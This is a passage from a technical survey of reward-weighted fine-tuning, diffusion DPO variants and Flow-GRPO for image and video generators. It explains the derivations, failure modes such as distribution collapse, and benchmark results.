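where Z_N again makes the total equal one. Take three kinds of image with shares of 70%, 25% and 5% and weights of 1, 2 and 4. After one round, the products are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives shares of about 50%, 36% and 14%. After five rounds, the weights have become 1, 32 and 1,024, and the shares are about 1%, 13% and 85%. After ten, the rarest kind makes up more than 99% of the output.

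If every image has a positive weight and one image has the highest weight, the distribution converges to that single image as N grows, not just to the best kind of image. The user then gets the same image every time they enter a given prompt. This can happen even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

With exponential weights, the collapse happens because each added round lowers the effective β. Since exp(r/β)^N equals exp(N·r/β), N rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by N. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1. A developer who adds rounds until the reward stops rising is therefore steadily weakening the penalty for leaving the reference model, perhaps without realizing it. The theorem assumes perfect learning in every round, so a real run will deviate from it. For example, a small batch may contain no images of a rare kind, in which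 case their high weight has no effect.

### A penalty on the distance moved

To stop the collapse, Fan and colleagues limit how far the generator moves, as measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance. One can think of two distributions as two piles of sand of equal size. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the average squared distance the grains travel when one pile turns into the other by the cheapest possible plan. Nobody can compute this for a real image generator, but there is an upper bound:

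W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · ∫₀¹ E‖v_θ − v_ref‖² dt

Here L limits how quickly the reference model's velocity can change from one noisy picture to a neighboring one. The factor e^(2L) may be enormous, so the bound says little about the actual distance. It does justify a penalty that is easy to compute, because if the two velocities agree everywhere, the distance is zero. The full loss is

L = E[ w(x₀) · ‖v_θ − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + α · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ]

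At each noisy picture, the velocity that minimizes this loss is an average of two others:

v = (w̄ · v_w + α · v_ref) / (w̄ + α)

where v_w is the velocity that the weighted loss alone would produce and w̄ is the average weight of the images that could lie behind that noisy picture. When α equals w̄, the result is halfway between them. The reference model keeps its influence in every round, although its share shrinks as the generator improves and w̄ rises. The size of the weights now matters too, since multiplying them all by ten weakens the penalty tenfold.

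Fan and colleagues present their penalty as an alternative to the KL penalty, which they consider too computationally demanding for flow matching. The two penalties are similar, since the KL penalty for a random denoising step also reduces to a squared difference in predictions.

The penalty was tested by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on the prompt "a cat in the sky", with CLIP similarity as the reward. Diversity was measured as the average distance between the CLIP vectors of the generated images. The original model had a CLIP score of 28.7 and a diversity of 4.78. The comparison methods were RAFT, which keeps the top-ranked images, and the related method ReFT.

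| Method | CLIP score without penalty | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity without penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting | 33.6 | 35.5 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.3 | 30.9 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.3 | 32.0 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The gain in diversity is expected from the theory. The higher CLIP scores are surprising, because a penalty should lower the reward somewhat. Perhaps a generator that trains on nearly identical copies of its own pictures stops producing better ones. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment used a single prompt and measured success by the reward itself.

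### Learning from bad images

With weights that cannot be negative, a generator can ignore bad images during training but cannot learn to avoid them. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that learns from both good and bad images. For each prompt, the current generator makes a group of images, 24 in most of the experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, divides by a normalizing factor, clips the result to between −1 and 1, and rescales it to a number r between 0 and 1, so an image with an average score gets 0.5.

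It then mixes the velocity of the model in training, v_θ, with that of the older copy that made the images, v_old, in two ways:

v⁺ = v_old + b · (v_θ − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − b · (v_θ − v_old)

The constant b is usually 1 or 0.1. The loss compares both mixtures with the true velocity of the image:

L = E[ r · ‖v⁺ − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − (x₁ − x₀)‖² ]

For a very good image, r is 1 and only the first term remains. Training moves v⁺ toward the image, and v_θ moves with it. For a very bad image, only the second term remains, so v⁻ has to move toward the image. Since v⁻ is the mirror image of v⁺ on the other side of v_old, this moves v_θ away. Multiplying out the squares gives the optimum at a noisy picture x_t:

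v_θ = v_old + (1/b) · E[ (2r − 1) · (x₁ − x₀ − v_old) | x_t ]

Fine-tuning moves the velocity toward each image with a strength of 2r − 1, where r is the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength is +1 for the best image, 0 for an average one, and −1 for the worst, so the velocity moves away from images that are worse than average. A smaller b makes the step larger.

The loss uses only the finished images, their rewards and fresh noise. It does not require the probability that the generator would produce an image, or a record of the denoising steps that led to it. Any sampler can therefore generate the images, including the fast deterministic ones, which the reinforcement-learning method Flow-GRPO cannot use for training.

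Zheng and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the good images alone would determine the direction of the update. But in their experiments, the reward collapsed almost immediately when they removed the term for bad images, probably because the generator trains on its own outputs. If all of them share a flaw, such as slight blur, training only on the good ones copies the flaw in every round. With both terms, when r averages 0.5, the bad images push the generator away from the flaw roughly as strongly as the good images push it toward the flaw.

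In four direct comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain the right objects, counts, colors and positions, it raised the model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The starting score of 0.24 is a little misleading because it was measured without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, which people normally use, the model scores 0.63 before fine-tuning. DiffusionNFT's final model doesn't need guidance, which halves the number of network passes at each sampling step.

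DiffusionNFT trains quickly partly because it does not use a strong KL penalty. *GARDO* (2025) reports that when plain DiffusionNFT was trained on GenEval, its scores fell on aesthetic and preference metrics that were not part of its reward. A KL penalty largely prevented this, but the GenEval score had reached only 0.72 after 400 steps. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a penalty whose strength adapts during training kept the reward high and reduced the blank white backgrounds that DiffusionNFT tended to produce.

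The method can also become unstable. Zheng and colleagues had to update the older copy slowly, as a moving average of the trained model, because replacing it after every round led to collapse. *DiffusionART* (2026) traces part of the instability to the formula's assumption that v_old is the ideal velocity for pictures that the algorithm has noised again. In practice the two differ, so good images pull the model toward the ideal velocity and bad images push it away, an effect unrelated to reward. The paper proposes applying the updates to the intermediate pictures that the sampler passed through.

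### Negative weights in the ordinary loss

The weight can also be negative. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) weights each image's loss by its advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the average for its prompt, divided by a standard deviation. Training pushes the network to predict the velocity better for images with a positive advantage and worse for those with a negative one.

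This is simpler than DiffusionNFT, but a squared error with a negative weight has no minimum, because the error can grow without limit. DiffusionNFT's loss always has a minimum because its two coefficients add up to 1. Xue and colleagues keep the training stable by using each batch for only one update and by penalizing the squared difference from a slowly moving copy of the model.

Xue and colleagues also explain why such methods learn faster than reinforcement learning over denoising steps. A method that rewards single steps implicitly trains the network to predict the slightly less noisy picture that the sampler produced next, while pretraining uses the clean picture as the target. Both targets are correct on average, but the noisy one varies more, and the extra variance grows as the two noise levels get closer. When Xue and colleagues pretrained small generators with noisy targets, the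 generators still learned correctly but took considerably longer.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method matched Flow-GRPO's PickScore in 28 GPU-hours instead of 956, about 35 times faster, and its GenEval score about 17 times faster. On the larger FLUX.1 model, it was only about 7 times faster for PickScore and 8.5 times faster for legible text. Lower variance probably explains only part of the speedup, because their runs also used a different sampler and no guidance.

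### Generators that need only a few steps

Many products use generators that make a picture in one to four steps. MeanFlow models do so by predicting the average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to picture, which lets them cover that stretch in one step. But DiffusionNFT's derivation requires the velocity at a single point on the path. In *MeanFlowNFT*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied DiffusionNFT unchanged to several few-step generators. Training was unstable, and one generator collapsed within 400 training steps.

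Their solution uses an identity that connects the two velocities. Over a stretch from time t down to an earlier time s,

v(x_t, t) = u(x_t, s, t) + (t − s) · du/dt

The algorithm computes v from the network's prediction of u and applies DiffusionNFT's loss to v. Sampling still uses u and takes few steps. If the trained model and its older copy each use their own derivative to compute v, small differences between the derivatives grow until training collapses, so Huang and colleagues use the older copy's derivative for both.

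With four steps, the resulting version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 1.45 on ImageReward, compared with 1.41 for a 40-step model trained with DiffusionNFT. It was much worse at rendering text, with an accuracy of 0.65 against 0.91, but its training had included no reward for text. The method also works for video. A four-step version of the open video model Wan2.1 scored 84.3 on the benchmark VBench, compared with 82.6 for a 50-step version trained by reinforcement learning. Most of that lead existed before the new training, when the few-step model already scored 83.7.

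### When weighting works

Weighting works well when the generator already produces good images fairly often and the reward model scores them higher than bad ones. If a third of the images have the right number of dogs, every batch contains plenty of correct examples, and one or two rounds of fine-tuning make a large difference.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning fails when no image in the batch is good. If 1 picture in 100 satisfies the prompt, a batch of 24 has a 79% chance of containing none that do, and at 1 in 1,000 the chance is 98%. With weights of 0 and 1, the generator learns nothing from such a batch. Methods that compare images within a group still make the best one more likely, though it may be a poor image. Partial credit helps because a picture with two of three requested cats can then count for more than a picture with none. Zheng and colleagues use graded rewards for objects and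 text. Easier prompts can also help, since the network uses the same parameters for all prompts, as the tigers in the 2023 experiment showed.

Weighting also has little effect when the rewards barely differ, because nearly equal weights make w·q/Z almost the same as q. DiffusionNFT is guaranteed to improve the model only if the reward varies. When every image gets r = 0.5, its optimum is the old model.

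Rescaling the rewards can give small differences more influence on training, but it also magnifies errors. Suppose four images score 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02, a spread that may well be noise in the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation within the group gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, the same as for scores of 20, 22, 22 and 24. Xue and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, across all prompts. If that is 0.7, the advantages shrink to about ±0.014, so a prompt whose images score almost the same has little effect on the generator.

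## Direct preference optimization for diffusion models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, whereas reward-weighted fine-tuning needs a score for every image. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. Later that year, Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO, which most later methods either modify or use as a baseline.

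### From a reward to a log-ratio

The derivation, which Lai and colleagues give in full, starts from the exact solution of the common objective:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β · log[p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β · log Z(c)

Replacing p* in the formula with any other generator p_θ gives the implicit reward of p_θ, which is the reward for which p_θ would be the best possible generator. With β = 1, a picture that p_θ generates twice as often as the reference model does has an implicit reward ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than a picture that both models generate equally often.

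Nobody can compute Z(c), but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model's difference between two scores. Putting the implicit reward into the usual loss for reward models gives the DPO loss for a winner x_w and a loser x_l:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(p_θ(x_w|c)/p_ref(x_w|c)) − log(p_θ(x_l|c)/p_ref(x_l|c)) ] )

Training therefore fits a reward model to the pairs, and that reward model is the generator itself.

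### From whole paths to four errors

Since p_θ(x|c) is too expensive to compute for a diffusion model, Diffusion-DPO assigns the reward to a whole denoising path x_T, …, x₀. The same inversion gives each path an implicit reward, and because both models start from the same noise distribution, its log-ratio is a sum over steps:

log[p_θ(path)/p_ref(path)] = Σ_t log[p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t, c)]

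Each term compares two Gaussians, which is easy to compute. But a preference dataset contains finished pictures without the denoising paths that produced them. An exact calculation would average over every path by which the current model could have reached the picture, and there is no practical way to sample those paths. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished picture, as in pretraining, and treats the result as a point on the path. This approximation probably gets worse as fine-tuning changes the model.

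The sum over all T steps is still inside the function −log σ. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. For example, if there are only two steps and they contribute 0 and 4, the loss at their average of 2 is 0.13, while the average of their separate losses is 0.36. Training can therefore minimize the average of the separate losses as an upper bound on the original loss. Because this bound is an average over steps, training can pick one random step per pair, as in pretraining.

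For Gaussian steps, the log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors in the predicted noise. Write e_w and e_l for the trained model's errors on the noised winner and loser, and mark the reference model's errors with "ref". The final loss is

L = −log σ( −s · [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

The scale s combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Each pair takes two passes through the model being trained and two through the frozen reference model. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both pictures, which makes the difference less random.

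At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose s = 1000 and training lowers the error on the winner from 0.102 to 0.100 and raises the error on the loser from 0.120 to 0.121. The bracket is then −0.002 − 0.001 = −0.003, the input to the sigmoid is 3, and the loss is about 0.05.

### How the winner can get worse

If the errors had instead become 0.104 on the winner and 0.125 on the loser, the bracket would be 0.002 − 0.005 = −0.003, and the loss would again be 0.05. This model denoises both images worse than the reference model does, but its error increased more on the loser, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error.

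Gradient descent can easily lower the DPO loss while raising the model's error on both the winning and losing pictures, because the two share a prompt and often much of their content. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the weights. DPO moves the weights along −(g_w − g_l). To first order, this changes the winner's error in proportion to −(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l), which is positive whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then g_w·g_l is 1.6. The winner's error rises by 0.6 units and the loser's by 2.4, so the gap between them widens and the loss falls.

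The loss doesn't prevent this, because a wider gap always lowers it a little further. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, show what happens in a toy example with two-dimensional points in eight clusters, four labeled good and four bad. A small diffusion model trained with Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of it.

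One fix is to shrink the loser's gradient when it would raise the winner's error. In the example, multiplying g_l by 0.625 or less keeps the winner's error from rising, and the loser's error can still increase. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) proposes a safeguarded loss for this problem and compares it with the plain loss under longer training. Another option is to add the ordinary denoising loss on the winner, so that a rise from 0.102 to 0.104 is penalized separately. Jiang and colleagues stop the fine-tuning early and use the resulting model only to guide the original one during sampling.

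### The first results

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and released both models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, later scored them on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts and compared them with models fine-tuned only on the preferred images, using the usual denoising loss.

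| Generator | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 0.2066 | −0.15 | 5.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | winners only | 0.2124 | 0.50 | 5.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.08 | 5.47 |
| SDXL | none | 0.2203 | 0.51 | 5.99 |
| SDXL | winners only | 0.2224 | 0.58 | 5.92 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2256 | 0.76 | 5.99 |

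Diffusion-DPO improved both generators, but on the older one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on only the preferred images worked better. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result. Averaged over five automatic scorers, the released Diffusion-DPO model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 67.1% of the test prompts, while a model trained on only the preferred images beat the original on 76.8%.

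*Diffusion-RPO* (2024) attributes this partly to the source of the pictures. Those in Pick-a-Pic come from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They are much better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so training it to imitate them helps a lot. The finished SDXL already produces better pictures than these, and imitating them made it worse in the paper's tests. DPO can still help SDXL because it learns from the difference between two pictures, even when both are worse than what SDXL produces.

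### Using the model's own paths

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, D3PO, also from 2023, uses a loss similar to Diffusion-DPO's but takes the noisy pictures from the model's own denoising process instead of adding noise artificially. It treats denoising as a series of decisions and makes each decision that led to the winner more likely relative to those that led to the loser. A dataset of finished pictures is not enough for this, so the developer has to generate new pictures, save the intermediate ones, and have the results judged.

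The published comparisons do not show that this is worth the extra effort. *ViPO* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) lists scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of Pick-a-Pic prompts. D3PO raised PickScore from 20.56 to 20.76 but lowered ImageReward from 0.01 to −0.12, while Diffusion-DPO reached 20.99 and 0.30. The two methods train on different images, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the approximation.

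### Likes and dislikes instead of pairs

Websites collect far more likes and dislikes of single images than comparisons between two images for the same prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, developed Diffusion-KTO to learn from such data. For a noised image and one denoising step it maximizes

σ( ±( β · log[p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t)/p_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t)] − Q ) )

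with a plus sign for liked images and a minus sign for disliked ones. Q is a reference point, the average implicit reward over unrelated images in the batch, or zero if that average is negative. A liked image should score above Q and a disliked one below it. The S-shaped curve comes from prospect theory, the account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses relative to what they have. In training, it means that images far from the reference point on either side have little influence.

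"Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility" tests its method, Diffusion-KTO, on Pick-a-Pic by splitting the preference pairs into individual liked and disliked images. An image that had won at least once counted as liked, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images, and training drew a liked one 80% of the time. People preferred the resulting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original in 75% of comparisons, to the Diffusion-DPO version in 69%, and to a version trained only on winning images in 72%. The study had only 300 responses in total. If they were spread evenly over the three comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

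Diffusion-KTO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO may come largely from imitating liked images. In Kang and colleagues' automatic comparison, the released Diffusion-KTO model had an average win rate of 76.5%, almost the same as that of a model trained on winners alone. The test also used labels derived from comparisons, so it does not show how well the method handles real likes, which depend on who sees an image and whether they click.

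### Loosening or dropping the reference model

DPO defines its objective relative to the reference model, which becomes a problem when the desired images look very different from those that model makes. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, call this problem "reference mismatch". Lowering β weakens the tie to the reference model, but they argue that it often harms image quality too.

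Their method, MaPO, drops the reference model:

L = e_w + (1/k) · [ −log σ( φ(e_w) − φ(e_l) ) ], with φ(e) = ( e / (exp(e) − 1) )^k

The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on the winner. In the second, φ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1, with smaller errors scoring higher. Because the scores are bounded, the benefit of increasing the error on the loser shrinks as that error grows. MaPO also distinguishes the two cases in the earlier example, since the first term is 0.100 in one and 0.104 in the other.

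Hong and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with MaPO and Diffusion-DPO for several purposes, including a cartoon style and safer output. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew as the target pictures differed more from SDXL's own. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, MaPO could draw a landscape in the new style, while Diffusion-DPO did not properly apply it. For general preferences, where the mismatch was smallest, both had a PickScore of 22.9, but MaPO had a higher aesthetic score (6.34 against 6.03). MaPO also took 14.5% less training time and 17.5% less memory.

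The price may be weaker prompt-following. On GenEval, the ViPO paper lists 52.8 for MaPO, 58.0 for Diffusion-DPO and 55.6 for the original SDXL.

Kang and colleagues keep a reference model but update it during training. When they replaced it with the current model every 32 steps, the generator soon lost the ability to make plausible images. They therefore monitor how far the reference model has drifted from the original and freeze it once the drift exceeds a threshold.

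### One label for every step

Each preference label is based on the finished images, but DPO applies it at every noise level. An image may have won because of its fine detail despite its worse composition. Composition forms at high noise levels, where DPO still trains the model to favor the winner.

Step-wise methods obtain a separate label for each step. In SPO, one such method, the generator produces several candidate next steps from the same noisy picture, and a scorer that can judge noisy pictures picks the best and the worst. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO had the highest aesthetic score in the ViPO comparison, 5.93 against 5.60 for Diffusion-DPO, but a lower ImageReward score, 0.17 against 0.30. It also lowered the GenEval score, slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 42.3 to 41.5, and from 55.6 to 52.8 on SDXL. LPO, a related method, raised GenEval to 48.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and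 59.9 on SDXL. Step-wise labels evidently do not guarantee better prompt-following, and the results depend heavily on what the scorer can recognize in a noisy picture.

A less demanding approach keeps the single label and changes how much each step counts. Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward in ten ranges of noise and found it much smaller in the early, noisy steps, so plain DPO learns little about layout. They sample those steps more often and give them more weight. These changes and the moving reference model together raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8%, slightly above the 76.8% for training on winners alone.

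### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward direction, KL(p*‖p_θ), is large when the generator rarely makes pictures that the ideal generator p* makes often. The reverse direction, KL(p_θ‖p*), is large when the generator makes pictures that p* would avoid. If the network could represent p* exactly, minimizing either would lead to the same result. Otherwise, minimizing the forward direction tends to spread the output over all the desirable pictures and the gaps between them, while minimizing the reverse direction concentrates it on the largest group.

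In the 2025 paper on divergence minimization, Li and colleagues show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes the forward divergence, at least when the training pictures come from the reference model. Their method, DMPO, minimizes the reverse one. If u is the number inside DPO's sigmoid, the loss for a pair is

L = σ(u) · log[σ(u)/(1 − α)] + σ(−u) · log[σ(−u)/α]

The DMPO loss compares the predicted chance that the winner wins, σ(u), with a target of 1 − α. With α = 0.01, the loss is lowest at u = ln 99, or about 4.6, and rises again if the gap grows larger. This removes the incentive to keep widening the gap past that point. It doesn't protect the winner, because the two cases in the earlier example have the same u and therefore the same loss.

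On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.54, compared with 0.08 for the released Diffusion-DPO model. On SDXL, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.76. The two methods were almost level on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where DMPO scored 1.25 and Diffusion-DPO 1.22, both well above the original model's 0.98. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because DMPO and plain DPO also use different targets. Giving DPO the same 99% target while keeping the forward direction would test that effect separately.

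In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues drew the preferred points from two clusters in a ratio of six to four. Diffusion-DPO spread its output fairly evenly across both, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. Li and colleagues count DMPO's result as a success, but if the clusters represented two styles, DMPO would amplify the majority's taste, just as maximizing a single score does.

### Preferences that form a cycle

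Like scalar reward models, all these methods except the step-wise ones cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose 80% of people prefer picture A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks A first, because A wins most often overall. With a weak KL penalty, the generator would then produce almost only A, although most people prefer C to A.

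Nash methods, which researchers first developed for language models, use the win probabilities directly instead of a score. Their goal is a generator whose outputs win at least half the time against those of any other generator. Such a generator is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two generators compete for the rater's vote. In this example, the solution is to make A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Against a rival that always makes A, this mixture wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 50% of the time, and the same calculation gives 50% against B and C. A generator that always made A would lose 60% of the time to one that always made C.

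To find the equilibrium, training typically compares the generator's pictures with others from the same generator or an earlier copy. That requires new pictures in every round and a judge to compare each pair, so it loses DPO's main practical advantage, the ability to learn from a fixed dataset. When preferences fit a single ranking, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to make the top-ranked picture every time, and the extra work gains nothing. Nash methods also don't give the generator information about which user a picture is for, so in the example, someone who wants A still gets it only one time in five.

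### Conflicting labels

The winner in a pair can be more beautiful than the loser but follow the prompt less well. DPO then raises the probability of everything about the winner, including its mistakes. ViPO used five automatic scorers to judge the pairs in Pick-a-Pic's second version, and all five favored the same picture in only 20.8% of them. The paper takes this as evidence that different qualities conflict. But some of the disagreement must be scorer error. Five scorers that each found the better picture 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, would all agree on only 17% of pairs even if no pair involved any conflict.

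Their first remedy, Poly-DPO, adds one term to the loss. With p for the predicted chance that the winner wins, it is

L = −log p + α · (1 − p)

DPO's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference. The pairs that most contradict the model therefore get the most weight, and those include many bad labels. Poly-DPO adds a term that multiplies the gradient by 1 + αp. With α = 8, which worked best on Pick-a-Pic, a pair with p = 0.5 has a weight of 2.5 and one with p = 0.05 has a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.5 and 0.95 under plain DPO. On GenEval, Poly-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.3 to 49.9, compared with 43.0 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, it scored 60.3 against 58.0.

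The second remedy is better data. The ViPO dataset has a million image pairs at a resolution of 1,024 pixels, made with recent generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, plus a smaller set of video pairs. The image pairs include 200,000 each for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, legible text, portraits and composition. Vision-language models labeled the pairs. In a check with 18 people, the automatic image labels matched the majority vote 84.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for individual annotators.

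The researchers first fine-tuned each generator on the winners alone and then applied DPO.

| Generator | Test | Original | After winners only | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 84.2 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | GenEval | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
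| FLUX.1 [dev] | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 83.8 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Legible text | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most of the gain on GenEval came from imitating the preferred images, many of which came from stronger generators. The rejected images mattered more for long prompts and for rendering text. Imitation made FLUX much worse at rendering text, but DPO raised its performance above the original level.

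On this dataset the best value of α was about zero, where Poly-DPO is the same as plain DPO. Li and colleagues conclude that a special loss is unnecessary when the data is good enough. They tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model whose own pictures are far worse than nearly all of those in the dataset, so the conclusion may not hold for a generator as good as the ones that made the data.

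Preference pairs can also be too easy to tell apart. When the researchers matched each winner with a loser generated for a different prompt, the model was soon predicting every label with certainty, and it learned to reproduce the winners rather than the qualities that made them better. A negative α, which reduces the weight of confident predictions, helped in that case.

### Real photographs as winners

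Even with newer generators, the preferred image in a generated pair may be bad, with hands only slightly less deformed than those in the rejected image. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng et al., 2026) therefore uses real photographs as the preferred images, so no one has to compare pictures.

One method builds preference pairs from professional photographs in HPDv3, keeping the more colorful ones. For each photograph, a program finds the part that draws the eye, and an old inpainting model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints that part according to the caption. The repainted version usually looks worse and is treated as the loser. Since the rest of the picture stays the same, the pair isolates a specific flaw, such as a distorted face, whereas the images in an ordinary pair may differ in many ways.

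Real photographs differ a lot from a generator's usual output, which makes DPO on them less stable. Chen and colleagues therefore use two stages. They first train the model to give real photographs a higher implicit reward than its own samples, up to a fixed margin. They then apply ordinary Diffusion-DPO to the repainted pairs, with the first-stage model as the reference.

With only 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached automatic scores comparable to those of models trained on human comparisons. The method also improved models already aligned to preferences. It still depends on human taste, because photographers and editors selected the photographs. The color filter and the lack of illustrations introduce further preferences. The losing images contain mistakes typical of a 2022 model, so a newer generator that no longer makes those mistakes may learn less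 from them.

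## Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Diffusion-DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. In online reinforcement learning, the generator makes new pictures throughout training, and a reward model or a program scores them. DiffusionNFT needs only the finished pictures. Another family of methods, closer to reinforcement learning for language models, trains on every denoising step that led to each picture.

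### Denoising as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, aiming to maximize its total reward. For an image generator, the state consists of the noisy picture x_t, the prompt c and the step t. The action is the next, slightly less noisy picture x_{t−1}, which the generator samples from p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c). The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished picture receives the score r(x₀, c). A picture made in 40 steps is therefore the result of 40 actions with a single score for all of them.

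Two methods from 2023 established this approach: DDPO, by Kevin Black and colleagues, and DPOK, by Ying Fan and colleagues, which added a KL penalty. Both build on the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average reward fastest:

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) ]

The sum runs over all denoising steps. Each step samples from a Gaussian, so its gradient moves the predicted mean toward the noisy picture that the sampler drew. If the finished picture scored well, the random moves that led to it become more likely. As in reward-weighted fine-tuning, any numerical score can serve as the reward.

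In practice, algorithms replace the reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, as Advantage Weighted Matching does. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the gradient the same on average but makes it much less noisy. Without a baseline, if a reward model scored every image between 20 and 24, each update would push to make all of them more likely, and the useful differences between them would be hard to detect.

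### Giving a deterministic sampler something to explore

The usual flow-matching sampler does not fit this scheme because it is deterministic. Each step has no alternative actions for training to compare and no ordinary probability density for the policy gradient to raise or lower.

Liu and colleagues solved this in Flow-GRPO by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one. For a step of size h, from noise level t down to t − h, the new rule is

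x_{t−h} = x_t − h·v − (σ_t²·h / 2t) · x̂₁ + σ_t·√h · ε, with x̂₁ = x_t + (1 − t)·v

The first two terms are the ordinary step along the predicted velocity v. Substituting x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀ into the expression for x̂₁ gives x₁, so x̂₁ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. The third term removes some extra noise, and the last adds fresh Gaussian noise ε.

For infinitely small steps, the removal and the addition cancel exactly in their effect on the distribution. The random sampler then produces the same distribution of pictures as the deterministic one at every noise level (the same marginals), although individual paths differ. The model doesn't need retraining. Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and a standard deviation of σ_t·√h, so its probability is easy to compute.

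The amount of randomness follows the schedule σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)). With a = 0.1, the generator explored little and learned slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it to 1.0 gave no further benefit. With still more noise, the pictures became so bad that every reward was zero and training failed.

### Comparing pictures within a group

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from work on language models. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward expected from a state, and use that prediction as the baseline. GRPO avoids the second network by generating several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. A picture's advantage is again its reward minus the group's average, here divided by the group's standard deviation.

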